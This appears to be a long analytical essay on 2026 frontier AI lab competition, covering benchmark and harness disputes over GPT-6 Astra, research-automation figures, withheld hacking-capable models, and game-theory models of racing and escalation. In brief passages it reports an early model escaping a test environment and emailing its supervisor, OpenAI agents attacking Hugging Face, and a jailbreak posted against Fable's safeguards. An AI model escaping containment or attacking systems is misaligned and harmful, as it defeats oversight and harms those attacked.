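Rivals' responses to capability claims are harder to predict. If a lab announces a model that puts it two months ahead of its nearest competitor, the competitor might catch up by skipping a two-month safety test. If the lead were three years, skipping the test would barely help, and the competitor might give up and build something else. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found both effects in a formal model of states racing to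 build a dangerous military technology. Revealing capabilities lowers the risk if the racers discover that they are far apart, and raises it if they discover that they are close. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes earlier work in which an actor that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, which makes the race more dangerous than if everyone knew the truth.

In mid-November 2026, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within four points of one another on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to scores thezvi reported. Because the leading labs are this close, a boast from one is more likely to spur the others than to discourage them.

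Keeping quiet about capabilities can also be dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to slow down but can see each other's progress only after a lag, because a new capability stays inside the firm until deployment. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting cheating becomes. Honest reports about internal models would shorten the lag, and would also show each lab how close the others were.

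### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

Outsiders could check one of OpenAI's boldest claims for Astra almost immediately. The claim concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by exploring, but people can solve all of the games. On launch day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

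The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what information it keeps from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model chooses which notes to carry forward, and it may have to redo the reasoning behind an earlier move if its notes leave that reasoning out. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so Astra can build on its earlier work.

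| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. When both harnesses led to a solution, the Provider Adapter runs used about half as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and finished more than three times as fast.

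The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter score better reflects what a software developer can get out of Astra, since anyone can use the features it relies on. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's 99.9% score near the top and later compares it with 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote explains that OpenAI changed two settings to better match real-world use. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, so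 the 99.9% is poor evidence that Astra is better than its competitors.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went beyond the scores and told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). No one can prove this wrong, because it is a personal belief about a term with several definitions. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI, because its games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is much messier. OpenAI's announcement quotes an ARC Prize staff member praising the model but omits that caveat.

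Outsiders found other problems within days. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five results after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A mathematics score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then settled at 83%. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. Two Stanford researchers called the revisions "benchmaxxing", meaning re-running tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on AI data, was more forgiving and said that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch.

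The announcement also contained evidence against its headline. In OpenAI's results table, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, barely above Sol and 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1. Outsiders can discover exaggerations like these when they can check the claims, but the correction may come late. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses.

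### How much research does AI do at each lab?

No public test can measure research automation the way ARC-AGI-3 measured game playing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the labs. Two labs published some of this internal evidence in September 2026.

OpenAI went first, announcing in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had built an "automated research intern". Altman had said in October 2025 that the deadline was September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, so OpenAI had promised the milestone, defined it and then judged that it had met it on time.

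Eleven days later Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | An automated "research intern" | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development |
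| What the term means | The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| Other main figure | 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday | AI collaborates or leads in more than 90% of the work |
| Evidence | Records of how researchers use agents, with an AI system judging whether tasks succeeded | Internal work records, including Slack messages |
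| What people still do | Set priorities, and step in at least once in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Supervise, since Claude is not fully autonomous in any area measured |

These figures can't be used to rank the two companies, because each company reports a different measure. For example, one lab's agents might do three days of work for every human workday, but with researchers directing each step. Another lab's agents might do only half a day of work per human workday, but complete a quarter of all tasks from a single prompt. The first lab would look far ahead on OpenAI's measure, and the second on Anthropic's. Nobody outside the companies knows how either would score on the other's measure.

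Each number also depends on choices that outsiders can't inspect. A researcher who starts four agents and throws away the work of three will raise OpenAI's ratio. eWeek notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers are handing over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A percentage depends on how the lab divides its work into tasks. If people lead three tasks and Claude leads one, Claude's share is 25%, but recording Claude's task as three smaller ones would raise that share to 50%.

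The rise in Anthropic's figure is more informative than its level, provided the company used the same method throughout. Mint gives a starting point of less than 1% in February, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* gives zero in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. Any of these would mean a steep rise in about half a year.

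Even a perfect measure of AI's share of the work wouldn't show how fast research is progressing. OpenAI warns that overall progress will probably lag behind its measures of activity, because researchers will get stuck on whatever is hardest to automate. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives an example from Anthropic, where human code review had already become the bottleneck.

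A lab can have reasons to push such figures up or down. Investors may like a high number, but it also suggests that dangerous capabilities are near, which can bring stricter safeguards. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined a risk report that Anthropic had produced in February. METR doubted that surveys of this kind yield well-calibrated answers, and thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR worried that Anthropic had understated its progress rather than exaggerated it.

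Anthropic asked other developers to publish similar figures regularly, using a public method, so that outsiders could compare them. Anthropic and OpenAI already have a common starting point, because OpenAI sorted its agents' work using another of Epoch AI's classifications. Even with a shared method, each lab would still be assessing itself.

### Withheld models

OpenAI published its figures on automated research the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the dangers of faster progress. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called for labs to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Both messages implied that OpenAI's systems were becoming very powerful. Any lab that warns its own model is dangerous is also claiming that the model is powerful, and it can make the warning more believable by holding the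 model back.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, but it provided little evidence that the danger had been as great as OpenAI feared.

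Anthropic had much stronger evidence when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, The Next Web reports, and an early version had escaped a controlled test environment and emailed the researcher supervising it. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model, which it did not plan to release publicly, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. It gave access only to about 50 vetted partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

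Outside tests supported the warning. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Even an audience that distrusted everything Anthropic wrote could therefore believe that the model was unusually good at finding flaws.

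OpenAI's warning about Astra followed in August. Preliminary evidence on 7 August suggested that the model might reach "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework, and OpenAI had confirmed the rating by the launch. OpenAI described expert assessments that Astra, without its safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run an attacker's code in well-protected browsers. It also reported scores of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and 42.4% on a harder test. OpenAI listed these scores alongside those for office work and mathematics, so the warning was also a product claim.

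| Model | What the lab feared | What it withheld | Time until general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news and spam | The full model, while it released smaller ones | About nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Discovery and use of software flaws | The model, except from about 50 partners | About nine weeks, for a guarded version |
| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | The same | Advanced hacking help, which the public version refuses to give | About four weeks after the first evidence, starting with selected customers |

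The stated dangers grew between 2019 and 2026, while the labs held back less and for a shorter time. Better safeguards may explain that, since in 2019 OpenAI had no reliable way to release GPT-2 while blocking its harmful uses. Even so, a danger warning now requires less sacrifice from a lab than before. For example, OpenAI responded to Astra's possible Critical rating by restricting research on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Work on other models expanded enough to make up about 85% of the decline, so OpenAI lost some time on its best model but kept nearly all of this training capacity busy.

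Landolt and colleagues explain why giving defenders early access to a model could be better than releasing it to everyone at once or withholding it. In their game, a lab chooses when defenders and attackers receive the model. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers have fewer steps and can study the patch to discover what it fixed. They keep their advantage if neither side gets the model, or if both get it at once, since both then work faster. Early access gives defenders time to finish before attackers do.

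This is a good reason for something like Project Glasswing, whether or not the publicity also helped Anthropic, but it can't show that this was Anthropic's reason. The researchers assume that the lab values the defenders' welfare and weighs it against the losses from delay. They also used a panel of language models to estimate how capable each side would be, so their finding that early access works across a wide range of cases depends partly on those estimates.

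### What the June restrictions cost Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocked high-risk requests. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5. The order covered foreign employees of American companies, including Anthropic's own, and Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. The government was worried about a method posted on X for getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method exposed only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities", according to The Next Web.

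Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was back on general sale by 1 July.

Anthropic's loss is easier to state in time than in money. It sold Fable 5 for about four days, then could not sell it for more than two weeks. According to The Next Web, the model had topped every major benchmark and briefly put Anthropic clearly ahead among publicly available systems. The company had filed for its stock market listing less than two weeks before the order, so it had to explain to potential investors that the government could shut off its best product overnight. European officials lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic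 offered it to them.

The Next Web concludes that being the safety-conscious lab makes a company a target. That is plausible given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Anthropic's warnings may not have been the main cause of the administration's reaction. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. The administration seems to have been reacting at least partly to what the models could do, which it might have noticed even if Anthropic had said nothing.

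The losses are also weak evidence of Anthropic's motives in April, because the company probably didn't foresee losing two models worldwide. After June, though, every lab could foresee a similar loss. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it knew that a frightening claim about hacking might lead the government to intervene. That makes its warning a little more believable than the same warning would have been in March.

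### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics of the labs argue that talk of catastrophe is good for business. A company that says its product could threaten civilisation also implies that the product is very powerful and worth investing in. The proposed remedy often involves more research by the same company. The Next Web, drawing on Business Insider, writes that the people best qualified to warn about advanced AI also stand to make trillions from building it.

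*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues more broadly that stories about future catastrophe distract people from harms already happening, such as strain on electricity grids, poor working conditions, invasive surveillance and the use of people's work without permission. Such stories can also build support for licensing schemes that, depending on how governments design them, amount to the "regulatory capture" David Sacks complained of.

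People inside the labs tend to find the marketing explanation strange. If fear of extinction sold AI products, the most commercially minded companies should talk about it the most. Meta has as much to gain from hype as Anthropic does, but has said far less about extinction. Junior employees also often express more fear than executives do, although impressing investors isn't their job, and some have left well-paid jobs because of that fear. Defenders add that a company tends to talk less about catastrophe as it grows and customers become more important to it.

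That last reply doesn't fit 2026 very well, because Amodei published a 19,000-word warning in January and Anthropic's warnings became more frequent as its listing approached. The comparison with Meta also has a weakness, because the same warning could be good marketing for Anthropic and bad marketing for Meta. Anthropic sells largely to businesses that may pay extra for a careful supplier, while Meta has built its reputation on other things.

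A sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. Mythos Preview is the clearest case, because outside tests showed that Anthropic was describing a real capability, and the description surely impressed potential customers. The charge that warnings are marketing is stronger against claims that nobody outside the lab can test, such as a prediction that a future model will escape human control, and against warnings that a lab uses to argue for a particular rule. Someone can accept everything Anthropic wrote about Mythos and still doubt that a licensing scheme is the right response. Present harms also don't make the warnings false, and AI hacking has itself been a present harm since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

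### Warning a rival

Rivals have a particular reason to be suspicious of a lab's danger warning, because the lab may gain if everyone else slows down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies this problem with two competing labs. Each has a private system for detecting danger and must decide whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show the other lab its evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows why a lab might discount another lab's warning. Suppose Lab A thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. If Lab B is honest, it will issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. A warning should then raise A's estimate to 69%. But suppose B wants to slow A down, so it still warns 90% of the time when the danger is real but also warns half the time when it isn't. The same warning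 should then raise A's estimate only to 31%. If A needs to be at least 50% sure before it starts the safety project, it will carry on as before, even if B is telling the truth.

Both labs can also believe the warning and do nothing. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed). Labs wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they are afraid of losing their place in the race. Suppose the project would save a lab from a disaster in which it would lose 100. The lab loses 10 by doing the project, and another 30 if it does so alone, because its rival pulls ahead. A lab acting alone needs the chance of disaster to be above 40%, but if both acted together, anything above 10% would be enough. At 25%, each waits for the other and both keep racing.

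According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. In the first example, if A could catch four out of five of B's false warnings, a warning that passed A's checks would again raise A's estimate to 69%. Showing a rival only the most alarming evidence can backfire for the same reason. If OpenAI had published Astra's 100% on ExploitBench and hidden its 42.4% on the harder test, a competitor that discovered the lower score would have had less reason to trust the next warning.

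This condition is awkward for the labs. The competitors best able to check a warning have models nearly as advanced, and they also have the most to lose by slowing down. A lab that is years behind would lose little by stopping, but it has no comparable model on which to repeat the tests. Governments also have difficulty checking warnings. Trump could not have repeated the labs' internal tests himself, and when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

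Nobody could dismiss an actual accident as a bluff, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an accident might not slow the race. If coming second is worth almost nothing, a lab that now fears a disaster more still has the same reason to finish first. The accident can even speed up the race. Suppose a lab thinks the chance of disaster is 10% if it builds the most powerful AI itself and 20% if its rival does. If it believes a disaster would mean a loss of 50, letting the rival win adds 5 to its expected losses. If an accident persuades it that the loss would be 100, letting the rival win adds 10, so the lab has more reason to hurry.

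July's attack on Hugging Face was a small accident of this sort. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused training, a less bleak response than the model predicts, probably because both labs had found faults in their own systems. According to the paper, an accident will change the race itself only if it is severe enough for governments to make labs pay for the harm they cause or share the winner's gains.

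## Why rivals keep raising their stakes

The training pauses after the attack on Hugging Face were short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra the same week its chief scientist called for labs to slow down. A party game used by economists shows how a lab can keep raising its stake in a race that its own leaders would rather nobody ran.

### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction for a dollar bill in which the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest bidder gets the dollar.

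The first bids in a dollar auction are easy to make, since anyone would like to buy a dollar for 5 cents. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes a later stage, when one player has bid 95 cents and the other $1.00. The trailing player loses 95 cents if she stops, but only 5 cents if she wins at $1.05. She bids, and her rival then faces the same choice with slightly larger losses.

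| Trailing bid | Leading bid | Result of stopping | Result of winning with the next bid | Seller's takings if bidding stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.10 | Lose $0.05 | Gain $0.85 | $0.15 |
| $0.50 | $0.55 | Lose $0.50 | Gain $0.40 | $1.05 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | Lose $0.95 | Lose $0.05 | $1.95 |
| $1.95 | $2.00 | Lose $1.95 | Lose $1.05 | $3.95 |

In every row, the trailing player ends up 90 cents better off if her next bid wins than if she stops. Bidding adds 10 cents to what she owes and gives her a chance at a dollar, so it is worth doing if she thinks her rival is more than 10% likely to give up. Her earlier bids don't affect this choice, because she owes that money whatever she does. Each bid can therefore be sensible even though the sequence ruins both players.

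The players could have avoided this by agreeing beforehand that one would bid 5 cents, the other would stay out, and they would split the 95-cent profit. Once both have bid, either can still stop, but only by taking the whole loss herself.

Shubik thought a dollar could sell for more than a dollar, and at parties it did. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proves that players who correctly anticipate one another never pay more than the prize on average. A bidding war between two such players uses up everything they hoped to gain. If a third stays in and keeps bidding past both leaders, all three can keep some of the gain. So when groups regularly pay more than a dollar, some of their members must be misjudging their rivals or responding to something other than money.

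### The war of attrition

Biologists use a similar model, the war of attrition, for two animals competing to hold out longer. Suppose two players each value a prize at V and pay c a month until one quits. The other then takes the prize, and neither gets any money back.

Let q be the rate at which a player expects its rival to quit, so that over a very short time t the chance is q × t. Staying in for that time costs c × t and wins V with a chance of q × t. If q × V is greater than c, the player should always stay, and if it is smaller, the player should quit at once. Neither player can predict the other's exit only if

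q = c / V

Since either player may quit, the contest ends at twice that rate and lasts V / 2c months on average. The two players together pay 2c a month, so

expected total spending = 2c × V / 2c = V

For example, if the prize is worth 12 and each month costs a player 1, each player has about an 8% chance of quitting in any month. The contest lasts six months on average, so the players together spend an average of 12, as much as the prize is worth.

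That is only an average, and the players together spend more than the prize is worth in about 37% of contests and more than twice its worth in about 14%. So an observer who sees two labs spend more than the market could ever repay can't conclude that either was foolish to start. Average spending also grows in proportion to the prize, so if both players come to believe the prize is worth ten times as much, they will spend ten times as much.

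The contest has another solution, in which one player is sure that the other will never quit and so drops out immediately. The winner then loses almost nothing. This gives each player a strong reason to look stubborn, but a promise never to quit isn't convincing, because a player about to quit would make it too. To be convincing, a player needs to do something that makes quitting less attractive for itself.

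### The psychology of escalation

Neither model depends on anyone caring about money already spent. The psychologist Barry Staw (1981) pointed out that past losses shouldn't affect a rational decision unless they are likely to recur, but that people may want to make up for them anyway. One reason is self-justification. People who put in more money can still hope to be proved right, without having to admit that starting the project was a mistake. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

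In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play managers making two rounds of investment decisions. Some students were responsible for the first investment and others were not, and within each group some learned that it had turned out well and others that it had turned out badly. In the second round, the students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail put the most into that choice. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) repeats this four-group design with language models in place of students.

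The result has not replicated well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support from a preregistered experiment.

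Staw's explanation, personal responsibility, is one of many possible causes that Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) examined in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, which combined the results of more than 35 years of research. They mention a possible example of escalation in the American government's rescue of the insurer AIG, which grew from $85 billion to $172 billion as new problems appeared. It is hard to tell from outside whether officials were unable to admit a mistake or correctly judged that letting AIG fail would be worse.

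*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied real commercial lending decisions and found less escalation when a bank monitored its loan officers more closely or replaced them. But some loan officers avoided the extra scrutiny by not downgrading a borrower's risk rating, and then lent that borrower more. Anthropic's staff faced a similar temptation under the company's old safety policy, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced a pause.

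People may also escalate because others approve of it. In experiments, observers trusted people who stuck with a failing course more than people who cut their losses. A chief executive who never wavers may therefore be signalling to investors and staff that they can trust him or her, which need not be a mistake.

A different explanation is competitive arousal, the excitement of rivalry, which can lead bidders to exceed their own limits. Researchers on auctions associate it with a few visible rivals, a deadline and an audience. Shubik seems to have understood this. According to Conversable Economist, he recommended a large crowd and a party "when spirits are high and the propensity to calculate does not settle in". Frontier labs also have a few visible rivals and a very large audience, but nobody has measured whether these conditions affect what their leaders spend.

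| Explanation | When a lab should raise its stake | What should make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rational contest | The prize looks bigger, or a rival looks likely to give up | A smaller prize, or a rival too far ahead to catch |
| Escalation of commitment | The leaders' own strategy has gone badly | New leaders, or closer monitoring |
| Competitive arousal | The rivalry is close, public and urgent | Time to calm down, away from the audience |

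### Compute spending and release dates

A lab's largest stake is its compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses to train and run models. Axios calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

Buying compute can show a rival that a lab won't quit. Suppose a year at the frontier costs a lab 10, of which 6 goes on chips and buildings and 4 on electricity and staff. The lab would save 10 by dropping out before it buys anything, but only 4 once it owns chips and buildings that it can't resell. It will keep going as long as it expects to earn more than 4 a year, so a rival that hoped to outlast it has less reason to try.

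The commitment is much weaker if the lab can resell or rent out its chips. If it could get 5 back, it would save 9 by dropping out, almost as much as it would have saved before buying them. Buying compute is therefore a weaker commitment when demand for chips is high, and a stronger one in a slump, when the lab might have to sell at the same time as its rivals.

A lab that wants to pause a project also faces pressure to use the idle chips. When OpenAI restricted its research on Astra in August, for example, work on other models took up most of the spare capacity. Once a lab has paid for its chips, training another model on them costs little more than the electricity and the researchers' time, so even a lab with no attachment to past spending tends to expand one project when it pauses another.

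Release dates work similarly, except that the lab stakes time. Suppose a model would earn 100 if released before a rival's and 60 if released after, and two more months of testing would make it second. The testing costs the lab 40, whether the model cost 10 or 90 to develop. A lab in a rational contest weighs that 40 against the faults that testing might find. A lab prone to escalation of commitment is more tempted to skip the tests if development cost 90 than if it cost 10, because its leaders need a success to justify the expense.

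People at the labs mostly explain the race by pointing to what their rivals might do, as Jared Kaplan did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Axios reported that employees of several labs who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman told reporters that pacing would be "in everyone's interest", and a player in a dollar auction might say the same about stopping. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

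These statements are all about future losses, not past spending, so they fit a rational contest better than Staw's account. But they are weak evidence, because Staw expected people to want to look rational, and an executive defending a failing strategy would also talk about the future. The labs' responses to their accidents are stronger evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of the work after bad news about their own models, whereas leaders who couldn't admit a mistake would have continued. The pauses don't rule out escalation in spending, since neither lab admitted by pausing that its overall strategy had failed. A better test would be whether a lab cut its investment after replacing its chief executive, while its rivals and prospects stayed the same.

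### Where the auction does not fit

A bidder in Shubik's auction earns nothing while the bidding continues, but labs earn revenue by selling access to their models. In the war of attrition, this revenue makes the competition longer. In the earlier example, the prize was 12 and each player's cost was 1 a month. Suppose each player now also earns 0.75 a month. Each month then has a net cost of 0.25, so the contest lasts 24 months on average instead of 6. The players together spend an average of 48 instead of 12, although their combined losses after revenue still average 12. If revenue covers the whole cost, neither player has any reason to quit, and the contest becomes ordinary business competition.

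The losers of an AI race keep useful things, including chips, trained models, researchers and customers. Suppose the losing bidder in the dollar auction got half of her money back. If she had bid 95 cents and her rival $1.00, she would lose 47.5 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05, so she would still want to bid. Once her bid reached $1.80, she would lose 90 cents whether she stopped or won at $1.90, so she would have no reason to continue. Shubik's original rules have no such ceiling. A lab that can sell its assets or turn to a less ambitious product has a similar limit, though it may be very high.

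Several labs may also win. If the runner-up in the auction received 60 cents, the player who had bid 95 cents would be bidding for the 40-cent difference between first and second place. To justify another bid, she would then need a 25% chance that her rival would quit, rather than 10%. This gap therefore matters more than the size of the first prize. Customers currently buy from several labs whose best public models are close in quality, which suggests the gap is fairly small. Someone who expects the first lab with AGI to dominate the others will think the gap is enormous.

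In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would dominate so completely. They write mainly about countries, but their argument is relevant to labs too. They set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each side does better by racing, whatever the other does.

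They object that these payoffs leave out much of the danger that racing creates, including loss of control over AI, misuse and war. Suppose a race, even by only one side, lowers each side's payoff by 1.5. A side that races alone then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. But if the other side races, racing too yields 0.5 and holding back yields minus 1.5. Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and the problem is one of trust. This is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasize the possibility of influencing the other side's choice. Two economic models from autumn 2026 examine that possibility for labs.

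### Three labs racing through takeoff

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends a fixed 5% of its compute on making models safer and divides the rest between making them more capable and serving customers. It picks one split and keeps it throughout.

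Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with a third if all three are level. Speed also adds danger, because safety researchers have less time to learn before each new level of capability, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three hoped to gain.

To decide whether to slow down, a lab compares the danger that another month would remove with what the month would cost it. Gan calls the smallest reduction in danger that would justify the delay a hurdle, and measures it in cumulative hazard, the chances of catastrophe added up over time. For a racing lab,

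hurdle = N × r + κ × (N – 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later gains, κ is how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, an r of 0.25%, a κ of 7.5% and a π of one half, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. N multiplies r because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5% comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

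If one rule slowed all three labs together, no lab's odds of winning would change and the danger to all three would count, so the threshold would fall to 0.25%.

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
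| Three labs, with head starts half as valuable | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These results describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios. He assumed that racing labs would use half of their compute for research, then chose the value of κ that produces this split. We therefore can't conclude from the model that labs will race this fast, only what would have to be true if they did. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would still reduce it to about 4%. But if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

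The 69-month figure also depends on the model's assumption that compute doubles every six months, whatever the labs decide. By the end of a 69-month takeoff, each lab would have nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, so even 0.06% of it would support a lot of research. Investors pay for today's rapid growth in compute partly because they expect the race to pay off. If a common rule discouraged them from investing, takeoff would last even longer.

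Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' goals. Labs that earn well from existing models might be more willing to delay the next one, or they might speed up to protect their sales. The results are also sensitive to κ and π, which matters for the same reason. If several labs can prosper and a head start is worth only half as much, three racing labs behave much more like two.

Gan tests a unilateral pledge by making one lab adopt the common rule's research share while its rivals choose whatever share suits them. The rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of this drop comes from the restrained lab's own slowdown, since on Gan's figures the chance would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals hadn't reacted.

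A milder pledge does little better by this measure. If the lab keeps its research at 10% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three labs do the same. Cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute lengthens a lab's takeoff by only about four months, because its compute keeps growing during that time.

In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize for winning is large compared with what each lab gets regardless of who wins, and speed up if the prize is comparatively small. The main scenario is exactly on the boundary between these two cases. An audience therefore can't assume that rivals will copy one lab's restraint, or that they will exploit it.

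A pledge that covers safety but not speed can lead labs to race faster. If every lab devoted 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would respond to the lower risk by raising research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to about 54%, but a common rule with the same share for safety would cut it to 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord won't slow the race, since it lets each company choose its own speed.

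### Keeping to an agreed pace

Labs in Gan's model choose a speed once, so none of them can threaten to speed up if another cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows such threats because its two firms can change speed at any time. The safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm is above that level. Firms in this model also earn profits continuously, which rise as their own models improve and fall as their rival's do.

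Suppose two firms can each make at most one unit of progress per period, and the safe level rises half as fast. A firm "paces" if it matches the safe level and "races" if it moves at top speed. Each unit of progress adds 2 to a firm's own profit growth and subtracts 1 from its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing, each makes an extra half unit of progress per period, so each firm's profit growth rises by ½ × (2 – 1) = 0.5. If only one firm races, its profit growth rises by ½ × 2 = 1. Whether the firms should race depends on how these gains compare with the danger of racing, expressed as a rate of disaster per period.

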